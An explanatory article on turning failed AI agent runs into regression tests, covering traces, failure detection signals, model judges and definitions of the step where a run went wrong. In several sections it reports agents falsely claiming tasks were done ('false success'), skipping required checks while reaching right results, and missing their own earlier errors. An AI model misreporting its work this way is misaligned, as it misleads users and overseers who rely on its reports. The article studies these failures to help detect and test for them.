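# Turning failed AI agent runs into regression tests

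## Agents, traces and regression tests

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. Companies use agents to write code, answer support requests and operate business systems. When an agent gets something wrong, its developers usually have a log of the run. To repair the agent and keep it repaired, they also need a test that the faulty version fails and the corrected version passes, and that they can rerun whenever the agent changes. Turning a log into such a test takes more work for agents than for ordinary software, and some of the research on how to do it is less than two years old.

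### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. The model receives a context, which is a text containing the developer's instructions, the user's request and a description of the available tools. It then produces an action, usually a tool call, which names a tool and gives values for its arguments, such as an order number. The program around the model, called the harness, executes the call and appends the result to the context. The model reads the longer context and chooses again, until it produces a final reply instead of another call. An action and the result that comes back, called an observation, make up one *step*. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) note in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that agents resolving issues in software projects often take more than 40 steps.

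Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of agent research, write the loop down formally. At step $t$ the agent has an observation $x_t$ and a memory $m_t$. From these it retrieves the relevant context $c_t$, reasons to an intermediate result $r_t$, and forms a plan $p_t$ that may reach several actions ahead. In slightly simplified notation, the rest of the step is:

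$$a_t \sim \pi(\,\cdot \mid c_t, r_t, p_t), \qquad o_t \sim T(\,\cdot \mid a_t), \qquad m_{t+1} = \psi(m_t, x_t, a_t, o_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the action, $o_t$ is what the tool returns, and $\psi$ is the rule that adds the new experience to memory. In the simplest agents, the memory is the context, and $\psi$ appends to it. The symbol $\sim$ means "drawn at random from", so the same context can lead to different actions, and the same action can return different results. Because each result goes into the memory, a small difference early on can change everything after it.

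An agent's environment is everything its tools can read or change, such as databases, files, websites or a payment service. The environment's state is what these contain at a given moment, which can differ from what the agent reports. As Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, a flight-booking agent may end its run by telling the user that the flight is booked, but the outcome depends on whether a reservation exists in the database.

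### What a trace stores

A *trace* is the stored record of one agent run's messages, model outputs, tool calls and tool results, in order. Some authors call it a transcript or a trajectory. Huo and colleagues list four kinds of information in each step of a trace: the agent's reasoning, the response or action it proposed, the action it took, and the observation that followed.

A stored trace may hold much less than this. OpenTelemetry, an open project that defines common formats for monitoring data, has a draft format for agents. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* recommends recording the model's name, sampling settings and token counts where they apply, but makes the messages, system instructions and tool definitions opt-in. This is reasonable, since messages often contain personal data and tool definitions can be large. But a company that keeps the defaults may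 find after a failure that its trace shows a particular model read 9,000 tokens and wrote 200, without any of the text needed to rebuild the agent's context.

A trace that contains all the text of a run still records only the agent's side of it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the example of an agent that appears to send the same payment instruction twice. The transcript shows two requests and two responses, which usually isn't enough to tell whether the payment service paid twice or one payment left two visible records. To find out, someone has to check the payment service, or the harness has to have logged the dispatch of the request, its external effect and the saving of the result as separate events. A trace that is easy to read may therefore be useless for restarting the agent from the middle of the run. Jarmak treats these two uses as separate properties of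 a trace, noting that a shared format lets different tools identify a model call without giving them enough information to reconstruct how the call changed the state.

### An invented example: the refund agent

In an invented example, a support agent handles a complaint about a late order worth €180. The company's current policy compensates customers for late orders at 10% of the order's value, up to €20, so it owes this customer €18. The agent takes twelve steps, four of which matter.

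| Step | What the agent does | What comes of it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Opens the compensation policy | It gets an outdated version: 15%, no cap |
| 8 | Computes the compensation | 15% of €180 is €27 |
| 9 | Issues the refund | €27 goes to the customer, and nobody can undo the payment |
| 12 | Reports the ticket resolved | The run ends normally |

The company has overpaid by €9, but nothing in the run raised an error. The policy lookup returned a document, the multiplication at step 8 is correct for the rule in that document, and the payment service accepted the refund. This is a *silent failure*, a failed run that raises no error and ends with a normal-looking reply. A conventional program often stops with an error message near the fault, which gives the programmer somewhere to start looking, whereas this log ends with a resolved ticket.

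An agent's report that it has finished is poor evidence that it has succeeded. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) studied coding agents working through chains of requests. Every failure the researchers classified came after the agent had submitted the request as complete.

General-purpose checks might not catch the refund either. Anthropic sketches a test for an agent that handles a refund for a frustrated customer. Among other things, the test requires a resolved ticket and a processed refund of no more than 100. A €27 refund satisfies these requirements. The sketch also has a language model judge whether the agent based its reply on the policy it retrieved. The invented agent did, but it had retrieved the wrong policy. The sketch is only meant to illustrate the available kinds of check, but catching this failure takes a check that somebody wrote using the current policy.

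### Why a failed run is not yet a test

In ordinary software, a regression is a fault in something that used to work. Suppose a calendar program crashes on 29 February. A programmer corrects the fault, then writes a short test that gives the program that date and checks the answer. The old code fails this test and the corrected code passes it. From then on, a server runs the test after every change. Programmers do this because old faults come back when someone loses the correction while merging two versions of the code, or redesigns the feature and repeats the mistake.

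A *regression test* is a repeatable test, built from a past failure, that shows whether the failure has returned. It needs a known starting state, an input, and a *checker*, the rule or program that decides whether the run passed. Anthropic advises teams with no tests for their agents to start with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. It advises teams whose agents are already in use to look for tasks in their bug tracker and support queue.

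For the calendar program, the bug report nearly is the test. The refund trace is much further from being one.

**Model outputs vary.** The calendar test gives the same result every time it runs on the same code, but an agent may fail on Monday and pass on Tuesday without any change to it. Programmers call an ordinary test that behaves like this "flaky", and Huo and colleagues compare agents' variability to that of flaky tests. Suppose (another invented number) that the refund agent opens the outdated policy in three runs out of ten. If a developer changes nothing and reruns the agent, it will pass with probability 0.7, and three reruns will all pass with probability $0.7^3$, or about 34%. So even three clean reruns are weak evidence of a repair. Some model providers accept a seed, a number meant to make the random choices repeatable, but OpenTelemetry describes requests with the same seed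 only as "more likely to return same result".

The variation also makes runs harder to check. Two replies to the customer can differ in every sentence and both be fine, so comparing the new output with a stored one doesn't work. The checker has to accept all the good runs and still reject any that repeat the €27 error.

**The outside world has changed.** The refund went out at step 9. If a developer now sends the same complaint to the same agent on the live system, the agent will find an order that already carries a €27 refund. It may decline to pay, which looks like a pass, or it may pay the customer a second time. If a colleague deleted the outdated policy the morning after the incident, every version of the agent will pass, including the one that failed, so the developer learns nothing about the agent from the result. More generally, Jarmak notes that clock readings, random choices and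 calls to outside services may all come back different on a second run, so a system must record them during the first run to be able to replay it.

**The error may lie many steps before the symptom.** A developer reading the refund trace will probably notice the number €27 first, at step 8 or 9. But an agent that starts at step 8 already has the outdated policy in its context. A test starting there would measure whether the agent can notice that a document it has already read is bad. That may be worth knowing, but the test wouldn't measure whether the agent opens the right document. An improved agent that always picks the current policy could still fail it.

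In this example, the cause is five steps before the wrong number, and there are only twelve steps to read. Huo and colleagues describe runs of 50 to 200 steps in which a wrong decision at step 7 becomes visible only around step 50, after many later decisions have built on it. Errors are even harder to trace when several agents pass work among themselves. Qi and colleagues explain that a made-up fact or a misdirected message can travel through several rounds of interaction, making it hard to see where it started.

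### From bug reports to agent traces

Software engineers faced an earlier form of this problem with bug reports. In July 1999 the developers of the Mozilla web browser had more than 370 open reports that needed to be reduced to simple test cases, and they were seeking volunteers to help. *Simplifying Failure-Inducing Input* (Hildebrandt and Zeller, 2000) automated this work with delta debugging, an algorithm that removes parts of a failing input and checks whether the program still fails. It reduced one Mozilla crash from 95 user actions to 3, and 896 lines of web page code to a single line. The journal version, *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (Zeller and Hildebrandt, 2002), also isolates the difference between a passing and a failing case. The corresponding work on agents is much more recent. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025)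 proposed "automated failure attribution" as a new research area and released Who&When, a dataset of failure logs that took three experts about 84 hours to label by hand. In May 2026 Qi and colleagues described failure attribution as a distinct and rapidly growing field. Practice has moved more slowly. Huo and colleagues observe that developers inspect traces while debugging, but use tools separate from their test suites and rarely turn what they check there into automated tests.

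Turning a failed run into a test involves several operations in a fairly fixed order. Developers first find the failed runs. They decide what counts as the step where a run went wrong, and locate that step in the trace. They confirm the choice by changing that step and letting the agent continue. Next they restore the state that the agent faced after the *prefix*, the part of the run before the chosen step, and remove whatever the failure does not depend on. They then write the test and its checker from what is left. After that, they have to keep the test informative as the agent and the model inside it change.

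## Finding failed runs in the logs

A developer can only write a test for a failure that somebody has noticed. When an agent handles thousands of requests a day, nobody reads most of the traces, so the developer first has to pick out the runs worth reading. The right way to pick them depends on the kind of failure.

An *output-level failure* is visible in the final answer or in the final state of the environment. A *trajectory-level failure* is a failure in how the agent proceeded, whether or not the result is right. A run can have either failure, both or neither, and the table gives an invented example of each case. The examples use the refund agent and assume that the company also requires it to check the delivery record before paying.

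| | Path right | Path wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Result right** | The agent checks the delivery record, opens the current policy and pays €18 | The agent pays €18 without checking the delivery record; the order happens to have been late |
| **Result wrong** | The agent checks the record and the policy, but the order database holds the wrong price, €150, so it pays €15 | The agent opens the outdated policy and pays €27 |

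A check on the amount will flag a run when the database holds the wrong price, but the agent's developers have nothing to repair. Skipping the delivery record is a serious fault even when the €18 refund is correct, because the same agent will pay customers whose orders arrived on time. A score based only on results counts that run as a success.

*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls a right result reached this way "corrupt success". According to Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, that paper found procedural violations in 27% to 78% of the successes reported on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated airline or shop customers. How much these violations matter depends on which rules the agents broke. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) looked for rule violations in runs with a perfect score on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Of 723 violations in one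 group of traces, 449 were cases where the agent wrote to the user and called a tool in the same message, which is against the instructions but hardly matters to a customer. Another 11 were sums that the agent worked out in its reply instead of calling the required calculator, and it could get such sums wrong in a later run.

A path check also has to be specific. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) describes a method called Near-Miss, which tests whether the look-ups that a policy requires come before any call that changes something. The €27 refund might well pass this test, since the agent opened a compensation policy before paying. *From Evidence to Action* adds the condition that the look-up must concern both the entity and the state that the action depends on. That could catch the refund, provided somebody had recorded which version of the policy was current.

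Where such a record exists, developers can search for path faults on a very large scale. At Google, Saccone and Garikapati (2026, *Agent Distraction*) studied coding agents that stray from their task to act on old TODO comments, which are notes programmers leave in code about work still to do. They compared every TODO comment an agent encountered with the status of the linked bug and with the user's request. The bug tracker shows which comments are obsolete, so no one has to read the sessions. They found that 13% of sessions were exposed to the problem, though an agent may still ignore an old comment it encounters.

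### Final states, complaints and the agent's own report

The most dependable sign of an output-level failure is the state of the environment after the run. On τ-bench, each task comes with an answer, so a program can compare the final database with the correct one. A company has no answer key for live requests, but it can check rules that every correct run must satisfy. In the refund example, a nightly query for payments above 10% of the order value, or above €20, would find the €27 payment. Somebody has to think of the query first, and this one would miss an €18 payment for an order that arrived on time.

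The part of the state worth checking isn't always the obvious one. Google's *Driving the Agent Quality Flywheel from Your Coding Agent* works through "a failure that looks like success" in a travel agent that keeps the itinerary in its session data. The developer worries that a customer will change the dates halfway through and the agent won't honour the change. Checking whether the conversation ended with a plan wouldn't catch this failure.

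Users complain only about failures they notice and mind. The customer who received €9 too much has little reason to write. Customers may also take a long time to notice that something is missing, such as a refund that the agent announced but never issued. Advani calls such a false claim of completion *false success*. Of 9,876 runs on τ²-bench by agents from eight model families, 1,730 failed, and in 616 of those (36%) the agent's closing message claimed that it had done the job. Advani identified these claims by searching for phrases such as "has been processed". A person who checked 200 of the labels agreed with 91.5% of them.

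False success made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can check the state independently. This suggests that complaints are more useful when users can see what the agent has changed, though Advani cautions that one domain of this kind is not enough to isolate the cause.

Agents are poor at reporting their earlier mistakes. In *FEATUREARC*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten coding agents build 73 software features in successive stages, without telling them when a stage had failed its hidden tests. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent never noticed the earlier error. The agents included ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so newer models have this weakness too. Inherited defects also complicate the search, since 72.9% of failed later stages contained a defect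 from an earlier stage. If a company stores each stage as a separate trace, a monitor may flag a trace that doesn't contain the original mistake.

### Scoring runs automatically

Other signals can reveal a failed run without an answer key or a complaint. Tools return errors, stuck agents may take more steps, and a language model can read the trace and judge whether the run failed. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) compares several of these signals. Its main test set contains 660 τ-bench runs by an agent built on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and only 64 of them succeeded.

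They report each signal's AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the signal gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher score than a randomly chosen successful run, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking gets 1, and random scores get 0.5.

| Signal | All runs | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's internal activations | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |
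| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Tool errors (separate set of 165 runs) | 0.684 | – | – |
| Repeated actions | 0.670 | – | – |
| Transcript length | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
| Difference in wording from successful runs | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 |
| Model judge | 0.433 | 0.417 | 0.521 |

Counting steps takes almost no compute and identifies failed runs fairly well, but the link between length and failure depends on the task. On airline tasks, failing agents worked longer before giving up, whereas failed retail runs had slightly shorter transcripts than successful ones. A single length limit for both would therefore work badly on retail.

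The wording signal, which compares a run's text with the text of successful runs, also depends partly on who plays the customer. It scored 0.805 on an earlier set of runs in which GPT-4o played the customer, but fell to 0.547 when Naagarajan and Streif replaced GPT-4o with an open model and left the agent's settings unchanged. The activation signal rose from 0.781 to 0.810 under the same change. A good result for the wording signal with simulated customers may therefore not carry over to real ones.

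Activations are the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. At each step $t$, just before the agent acts, the monitor reads a list $h_t$ of $d$ such numbers (4,096 for this model). Using successful runs only, it has already calculated the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each number. The score of the step is

$$z_t = \frac{\lVert (h_t-\mu)/\sigma \rVert_2}{\sqrt{d}}$$

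which measures how far the model's internal state lies from its usual state in runs that went well. The score of the run is its largest $z_t$, so one very unusual step is enough to flag it. The method needs no examples of failure, and scoring a run takes about a millisecond on an ordinary processor. It does need access to the model's internals, which companies that rent a model through a commercial service usually don't have.

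The advantage of activations over step count is less certain than it looks in the table, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.708 to 0.857 for activations, 0.652 to 0.777 for step count). The study's main significance tests compare activations with transcript length and wording, not with step count. The results also depend on the kind of failure. In most of the failed runs, the agent gave up, often by passing the customer to a human. When Naagarajan and Streif kept only failures without a tool error, the AUROC for activations dropped to 0.624. On school mathematics problems, where a silent failure is a confident wrong answer, it was 0.809 with one model and 0.63 with another. Naagarajan and Streif note that subtle harmful actions may need different signals. The €27 refund is that sort of action, and these results don't show that activations would reveal it.

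### Model judges

According to Naagarajan and Streif, the most common way to monitor deployed agents is to ask a language model whether the run succeeded. Vendors also offer automatic grading as a product. Google's *Agent and Model Evaluations in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Are Now GA* describes grading stored sessions and traces against chosen metrics.

The judge in the table was a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters, given a single prompt without examples. It labeled 99% of the runs as failures. Since 90% had failed, most of its verdicts were correct, but they were useless for choosing which runs to read. Ranking the runs by the probability that the judge assigned to its verdict gave the AUROC of 0.433, which is no better than chance. Success on τ-bench depends on the state of the database, and a successful run can end in the same hand-off to a human as one where the agent gave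 up.

One prompt to one modest model is weak evidence against judges in general. Advani's broader test, published a few months earlier, used five judge models and five kinds of prompt to separate false successes from real ones on τ²-bench. No combination of model and prompt exceeded an AUROC of 0.65, even when the prompt included the benchmark's specification of the task. The judges gave completion scores 0.27 to 0.36 higher to runs that ended in confident language, regardless of what had happened in the database. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks that were not in its training data, but it needs labelled failures to train on, which a team with a new agent won't have.

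Advani also reports that judges reached an AUROC of only 0.54 on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps such as email and payments. This result is much weaker evidence about the judges' ability, because all 200 runs were failures. The agent had reported success in 100 of them and admitted failure in the other 100. The judges had to decide whether the agent had completed its task, so an ideal judge would have answered no every time. It could not have separated the two groups, and its AUROC would have been about 0.5.

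The judges in this study included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, all released in 2024 or 2025, and current models may well do better. But a stronger model that reads only the trace still lacks any information the trace leaves out, such as the current policy in the refund example. A judge with access to that policy and the company's payment records would be much more likely to catch the failure.

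### When failures are rare

In the τ-bench corpus nine runs in ten failed. A company would not keep an agent like that in service, and when failures are rare, even a decent ranking produces mostly false alarms. *Precision* is the share of flagged runs that really failed. Let $\pi$ be the share of all runs that fail, $r$ the share of failed runs that the monitor flags, and $f$ the share of successful runs that it flags by mistake. Then

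$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

Naagarajan and Streif report that when their detector wrongly flags 10% of successful runs, its precision is 0.25 if 5% of all runs fail and 0.06 if 1% do.

If 1% of 10,000 runs fail, the monitor flags 990 of the 9,900 successful runs. A precision of 0.06 implies that it also flags about 63 of the 100 failed runs. The team therefore gets about 1,053 alerts, 990 of them false, and the other 37 failures never reach the queue. If 5% of the runs failed, there would be 950 false alarms and about 317 real ones.

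This is still much better than reading traces at random. The team would expect 10 or 11 failures among 1,053 randomly chosen traces, so the monitor raises the yield about sixfold. A team that can read only a hundred traces would expect to find about six failures instead of one. Naagarajan and Streif conclude that such a monitor should rank runs for human review and not replace that review.

### Reading and grouping the failures

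Jarmak describes a review routine taken from Orosz and Husain. Reviewers start with at least 100 traces, chosen to vary in task, outcome, duration, model version and tool use. They read each trace from the first request to the end and take free-form notes. The main note identifies the first upstream failure, meaning the earliest one that materially changed the run's chances of success. Suppose an agent plans to edit the wrong module, edits it, runs a test in the wrong directory and misreads the result. The reviewer counts only the first of these four defects, the plan to edit the wrong module, because counting all four would give long, rambling runs too much weight.

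To check the chosen step, the reviewer asks whether the later failure could still have happened the same way if that step had been correct and everything before it unchanged. If the trace doesn't contain enough information to decide, the reviewer leaves the case unresolved. The reviewers group their notes into roughly five to ten categories only after they finish reading. Once the categories are stable, a team can test a model judge against expert labels and use it to label more traces.

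The sample should include traces from outside the alert queue. Jarmak wants it to include apparent successes where the agent skipped verification or depended on an unexplained retry, because otherwise the team will define failure as whatever its current evaluator already detects. The sample size is a convention with no measurements behind it. A hundred traces are enough to find the common problems, but a random sample of that size has a $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, chance of missing a problem that affects 1% of runs.

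Teams can also start from a ready-made list of failure modes. MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, is based on more than 1,600 traces and has 14 failure modes in three groups, covering faults in the system's design, in communication between agents, and in checking the work. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) applies MAST to 310 traces from ITBench, a benchmark in which agents diagnose faults in computer systems. Failed runs by Gemini-3-Flash, the most successful of the three models tested, contained 2.6 failure modes on average, compared with 4.7 for Kimi-K2 and 5.3 for GPT-OSS-120B.

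The most useful part of that study is its comparison of failed runs with successful ones. More than 90% of Kimi-K2's successful runs repeated a step, so repetition alone is not a sign of failure. Someone investigating an outage often has good reason to query the same measurement twice. A team that looked only at failed runs might have mistaken the repetition for a fault and spent weeks removing it.

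Deciding which failure modes are fatal was harder. Sebin and colleagues call incorrect verification the most prominent fatal flaw, citing a 52% increase in Gemini's failed runs over its successful ones, but later list it among the flaws that agents can recover from. Both can be true if the mode is common in all runs and more common in failed ones, but then a developer can't tell from the label alone whether it caused a particular failure.

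A general list can also omit failures that matter in a particular system. Jarmak reports that an early taxonomy for a set of experimental agent runs lacked the failure modes that proved most common in them, even though public taxonomies covered related categories. It seems sensible to read the traces first and then use MAST to check for anything the reviewers overlooked. Frequency alone should not determine the order of repairs, since a rare error that sends out money may do more harm than a common one that the agent corrects two steps later.

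Google has released software that automates part of this work. InfoQ's *Google Open Sources Ambient Quality Agent (AQuA)* (2026) describes a reference implementation, a working example for others to adapt, that analyses an agent's production sessions and verifies recurring failure patterns. The software then looks for their causes in a snapshot of the deployed source code. The snapshot matters because developers may have changed the prompt or the tools since the failure, so examining the current code could lead them to the wrong cause.

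Developers changed an agent's prompts and replayed 32 sessions. The number that bypassed seat selection fell from 15 to 2, and the number that omitted dietary preferences fell from 7 to 0. Tool errors would be unlikely to reveal skipped steps like these. The drop in seat-selection bypasses is too large to attribute to chance, but 32 sessions are too few to show that a problem is gone. Even with no omissions in 32 independent sessions, the true rate could be as high as about 9% at the 95% confidence level. If the developers used these same sessions to write the new prompts, the results will probably be worse on new ones.

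### Defects in logged traces

All of this depends on the trace recording the run accurately, which it often doesn't. Tool results can go missing. In a case Jarmak describes, a ticket service creates a support ticket, but the agent's process stops before storing the reply. A transcript rebuilt after the restart may show an unanswered request, or no request at all, so a reader could easily conclude that the ticket doesn't exist. Some systems also hold log records in memory and write them in batches, so a crash destroys the records that would explain it. Redacting personal data before storage leaves further gaps.

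When a run's context gets too long, many harnesses replace the older part with a summary, a process called compaction, and the model then works from the summary. A trace should include the original messages, the summary, and the point at which the summary replaced them. Suppose the refund agent's harness reduced steps 1 to 6 to the sentence "Policy: 15% compensation for late orders". A reviewer who has only the summary can't see that the agent opened an outdated document, and one who has only the original messages may blame the agent for ignoring a date that was no longer in its context.

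Parallel work makes the order of events harder to reconstruct. When an agent hands parts of a task to sub-agents that run at the same time, their records have to be combined, and differences between machines' clocks can put events in the wrong order. Jarmak describes two workers that start from the same state and each make a valid change, but the changes conflict when the system merges them. In a transcript sorted by completion time, the worker that finished last appears to be at fault. Retries can also make a trace misleading, because the second attempt may read files that the first one changed. Unless each attempt has an identifier and each sub-agent is linked to its parent, a trace can look consistent while mixing steps from incompatible executions.

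Differences in format also affect the signals used to find failures. If one tool stores an action and its result as a single record and another stores them as two, the same run appears twice as long in the second. A long run looks short when its sub-agents have separate logs. A limit on step count that works for one product may be meaningless for another, even when the agents behave alike. Shared formats such as OpenTelemetry's reduce the translation needed, but every field a company adds still has to pass through each tool that reads the traces.

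Some of this missing information is easy to save on the day of the failure but can't be recovered a month later. Jarmak advises keeping each failed run as a complete case: the request, the relevant starting state, the trace, the final outcome, the result of any verification and the reviewer's notes, with retries in their original order. For the refund agent, that means saving a copy of the outdated policy before a colleague deletes it.

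## What counts as the step where the run went wrong

In the trace of the invented refund agent, the agent opened the outdated policy at step 3, the wrong amount first appeared at step 8, and the money was sent at step 9. People could agree on all of this and still disagree about which step was the one where the run went wrong. Researchers call the step they blame for a failure the *decisive step*, but their definitions would pick out different steps here. The choice matters to the developer because it determines where the test will start.

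### The competing definitions

Zhang and colleagues based their definition, which they wrote for the Who&When dataset, on an imagined correction. Take a failed run $\tau$, and let $S$ be 1 for a run that succeeds and 0 for one that fails. Let $\tau^{(t)}$ be the same run with the mistake at step $t$ replaced by a correct action. In slightly simplified notation (theirs also records which agent acted), the decisive step is

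$$t^* = \min\{\,t : S(\tau)=0 \ \text{ and } \ S(\tau^{(t)})=1\,\}$$

The step where the run went wrong is the earliest step whose correction turns failure into success. When step $t$ is corrected, the steps before it stay the same, but Zhang and colleagues have the later steps "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness".

If everything after the correction goes right, correcting any mistake will rescue the run, as long as success was still possible at that point. Taken literally, the formula therefore picks out the first mistake in the run, even one the agent later fixed itself. The annotators were less literal and looked for the most severe mistakes when several agents had made them. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

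In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) disagree with the Who&When label for one run. A browsing agent fails to open some documents, and the Who&When label is step 3. But the agent in charge then gives the job to a file agent, and the work continues. At step 33 the file agent, which has already downloaded a paper, tries to read it from a path that doesn't exist. The run never gets past this error, so Barke and colleagues label step 33 instead.

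Their own definition of the decisive step is "the first unrecoverable failure". Their annotators mark every failure in a run, including those the agent recovers from, and then choose the earliest one in the causal chain that it does not recover from. But an agent may not recover from a failure even when it could have. The file agent had downloaded the paper, so a later step could presumably have opened it from the right place. In that run, "unrecoverable" seems to mean only that no later step did so.

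Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, define the step by what remains possible. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed traces. Write $\tau_{\le t}$ for the run up to and including step $t$, $C(\tau_{\le t})$ for the set of feasible ways to continue it, and $\oplus$ for joining the two parts. Then

$$t^* = \min\{\,t : S(\tau_{\le t}\oplus\tau')=0 \ \text{ for every } \ \tau'\in C(\tau_{\le t})\,\}$$

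The step where the run went wrong is the earliest step after which every feasible continuation fails. A language model can produce almost any action with some tiny probability, so strictly speaking, failure becomes inevitable only when the run ends or the environment rules out success, for example because the agent has made an irreversible payment of the wrong amount.

Chen and colleagues add a rule about roles. If one agent invents a fact and a later agent that is supposed to check facts misses the error, they place the decisive step at the checker's miss. The formula doesn't quite imply this, since another agent might still notice the error. This rule is a reasonable way to assign responsibility, but adding a checker to a system will move the label even if the original mistake is the same.

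*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) also uses the term "decisive error step" in Who&When, but defines it as the earliest incorrect action that contributes to the failure, even if correcting it would not have saved the run.

The *earliest divergence point* is the first step at which a failed run leaves a path that would have succeeded without switching to another such path. A developer who compares the failed run with a successful run of the same task can't assume that the first difference is this point, because that difference is often harmless. For example, the agent may look up the customer before the order in one run and after it in the other. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that several distinct sequences of actions may all lead to success. It treats a step's distance from the pattern of successful runs as evidence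 of an error, not as the error itself.

### The chance of success after each step

These definitions are easier to compare with the help of one quantity. Let

$$V(t) = P(S=1 \mid \tau_{\le t})$$

be the probability that this agent still succeeds from the prefix ending at step $t$. $V(0)$ is its success rate at the start of the task. At the end of a failed run of $T$ steps, $V(T)=0$. The changes along the way therefore satisfy

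$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(V(t-1)-V(t)\bigr)=V(0)$$

The falls in $V$, minus any rises, add up to the agent's initial chance of success. If nearly all of the loss happens at one step, that step is a natural candidate for the decisive one, but if the loss is spread over ten steps, choosing a single step will be somewhat arbitrary.

Suppose the refund agent has an overall success rate of 0.7 and occasionally notices the date on the outdated policy before it pays. The values below are invented, and $V$ stays constant at the steps not shown.

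| After step | $V$ | Fall at this step | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.70 | – | The agent has not opened a policy yet |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.60 | The outdated policy is in the context |
| 8 | 0.04 | 0.06 | The agent has settled on €27 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.04 | The payment has gone out |

Most of the loss happens at step 3, but failure becomes inevitable only at step 9. Until then the agent could have gone back, found the current policy and paid €18.

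| Definition | What it means for $V$ | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| First difference from a successful run | $V$ may not change at all | Possibly step 1 |
| Earliest divergence point | $V$ first falls appreciably | Step 3 |
| Zhang and colleagues: earliest correction that rescues the run | A correct action here would have left a way to succeed | Step 3 |
| Barke and colleagues: first unrecoverable failure | $V$ falls and never recovers | Step 3, or step 9 if recovery has to be impossible |
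| Chen and colleagues: every continuation fails | $V$ reaches zero | Step 9 |

In the run with the missing file path, $V$ presumably fell when the browsing agent got stuck, rose when the file agent took over, and fell again at step 33. The Who&When label marks the first drop, and the label by Barke and colleagues marks the second.

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) record both early and late points instead of choosing between them. They marked three points in each of 1,184 failed runs by command-line coding agents: the decisive error, the point after which they saw no recovery, and the first visible sign of trouble. Half of the runs had reached the decisive error by step 7, the loss of recoverability by about step 12, and a visible sign by about step 16. They call the interval between the decisive error and the loss of recoverability the "fix window". The models, which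 included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, are no longer current, so the step numbers may differ for newer agents.

Zhao and colleagues are careful to call these runs "empirically unrecoverable". They didn't see the agent recover, but that doesn't prove it couldn't have. In terms of $V$, they have found the point where the chance of success has probably become small. Measuring how small requires rerunning the agent many times from that prefix.

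$V$ also misses any mistake that the agent makes every time, because it describes that particular agent. The value before step $t$, $V(t-1)$, is the average of $V(t)$ over everything the agent might do next and everything the tools might return. In the example, the agent opens the current policy 70% of the time and then succeeds with probability of about 0.96. The other 30% of the time, it opens the outdated policy and succeeds with probability of about 0.10. $V(2)$ is therefore $0.7\times0.96+0.3\times0.10$, or about 0.7. If an agent opened the outdated policy in every run and never noticed the date, $V$ would start at 0 and would not fall at step 3 or anywhere else, although the choice at step 3 would be just as wrong. To find such a mistake, the developer has to compare the agent's action with a better one, as Zhang and colleagues do.

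The environment can also cause $V$ to fall, because a step includes the tool's result as well as the agent's action. If the policy search returns the outdated document no matter what the agent types, $V$ still falls at step 3, but the search tool needs fixing rather than the agent.

### When the goal was still reachable

In some failed runs, no step puts the goal out of reach. Naagarajan and Streif call a silent failure an *omission* when the agent stops while the goal is still reachable, and a *harmful action* when some step makes the goal unreachable. In one four-step omission, an airline agent reasons about the request, looks up the customer's details, reasons again and hands the customer off to a human. It never makes the reservation change the task required, but nothing it did prevented that change. $V$ falls to zero at the hand-off only because the run is over.

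To find out how common this is, Naagarajan and Streif used τ-bench's reference solution for each task, which lists the correct changes to the database. For every prefix of each failed run, they checked whether the remaining reference changes could still produce the correct final database. If the answer switched from yes to no at some step, they counted it as a verified decisive step. They found such a step in only 66 of 596 failures on τ-bench (11.1%).

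They ran similar experiments on τ²-bench and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs for coding agents to fix. For each bug, they applied the reference fix after each prefix and reran the project's tests.

| Tasks | Model behind the agent | Failed runs | Runs with a verified decisive step |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, telecom | GPT-4.1 | 199 | 87.4% |
| τ²-bench, retail | GPT-4.1 | 60 | 63.3% |
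| τ-bench, airline | Llama-3.1-8B | 154 | 36.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | CoderForge-32B | 198 | 7.6% |
| τ-bench, retail | Llama-3.1-8B | 442 | 2.3% |

The share depends on the agent as well as the task. On a smaller set of τ-bench airline runs, it ranged from none of 30 failures for an agent built on Mistral-24B to 35.3% for one built on Llama-3.1-8B. A team therefore can't assume that a benchmark figure holds for its own agent.

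Naagarajan and Streif first checked whether the test reproduced each benchmark's own scores on complete runs. It agreed in all 100 telecom runs but in only 80 of 100 on τ²-bench's airline tasks, so they left those tasks out. A harder problem is that the database tests apply the reference changes but don't undo anything else. An agent that has saved a wrong address could often correct it later, but the test will count the run as lost if the reference solution doesn't touch the address. The shares for τ-bench and τ²-bench may therefore be too high.

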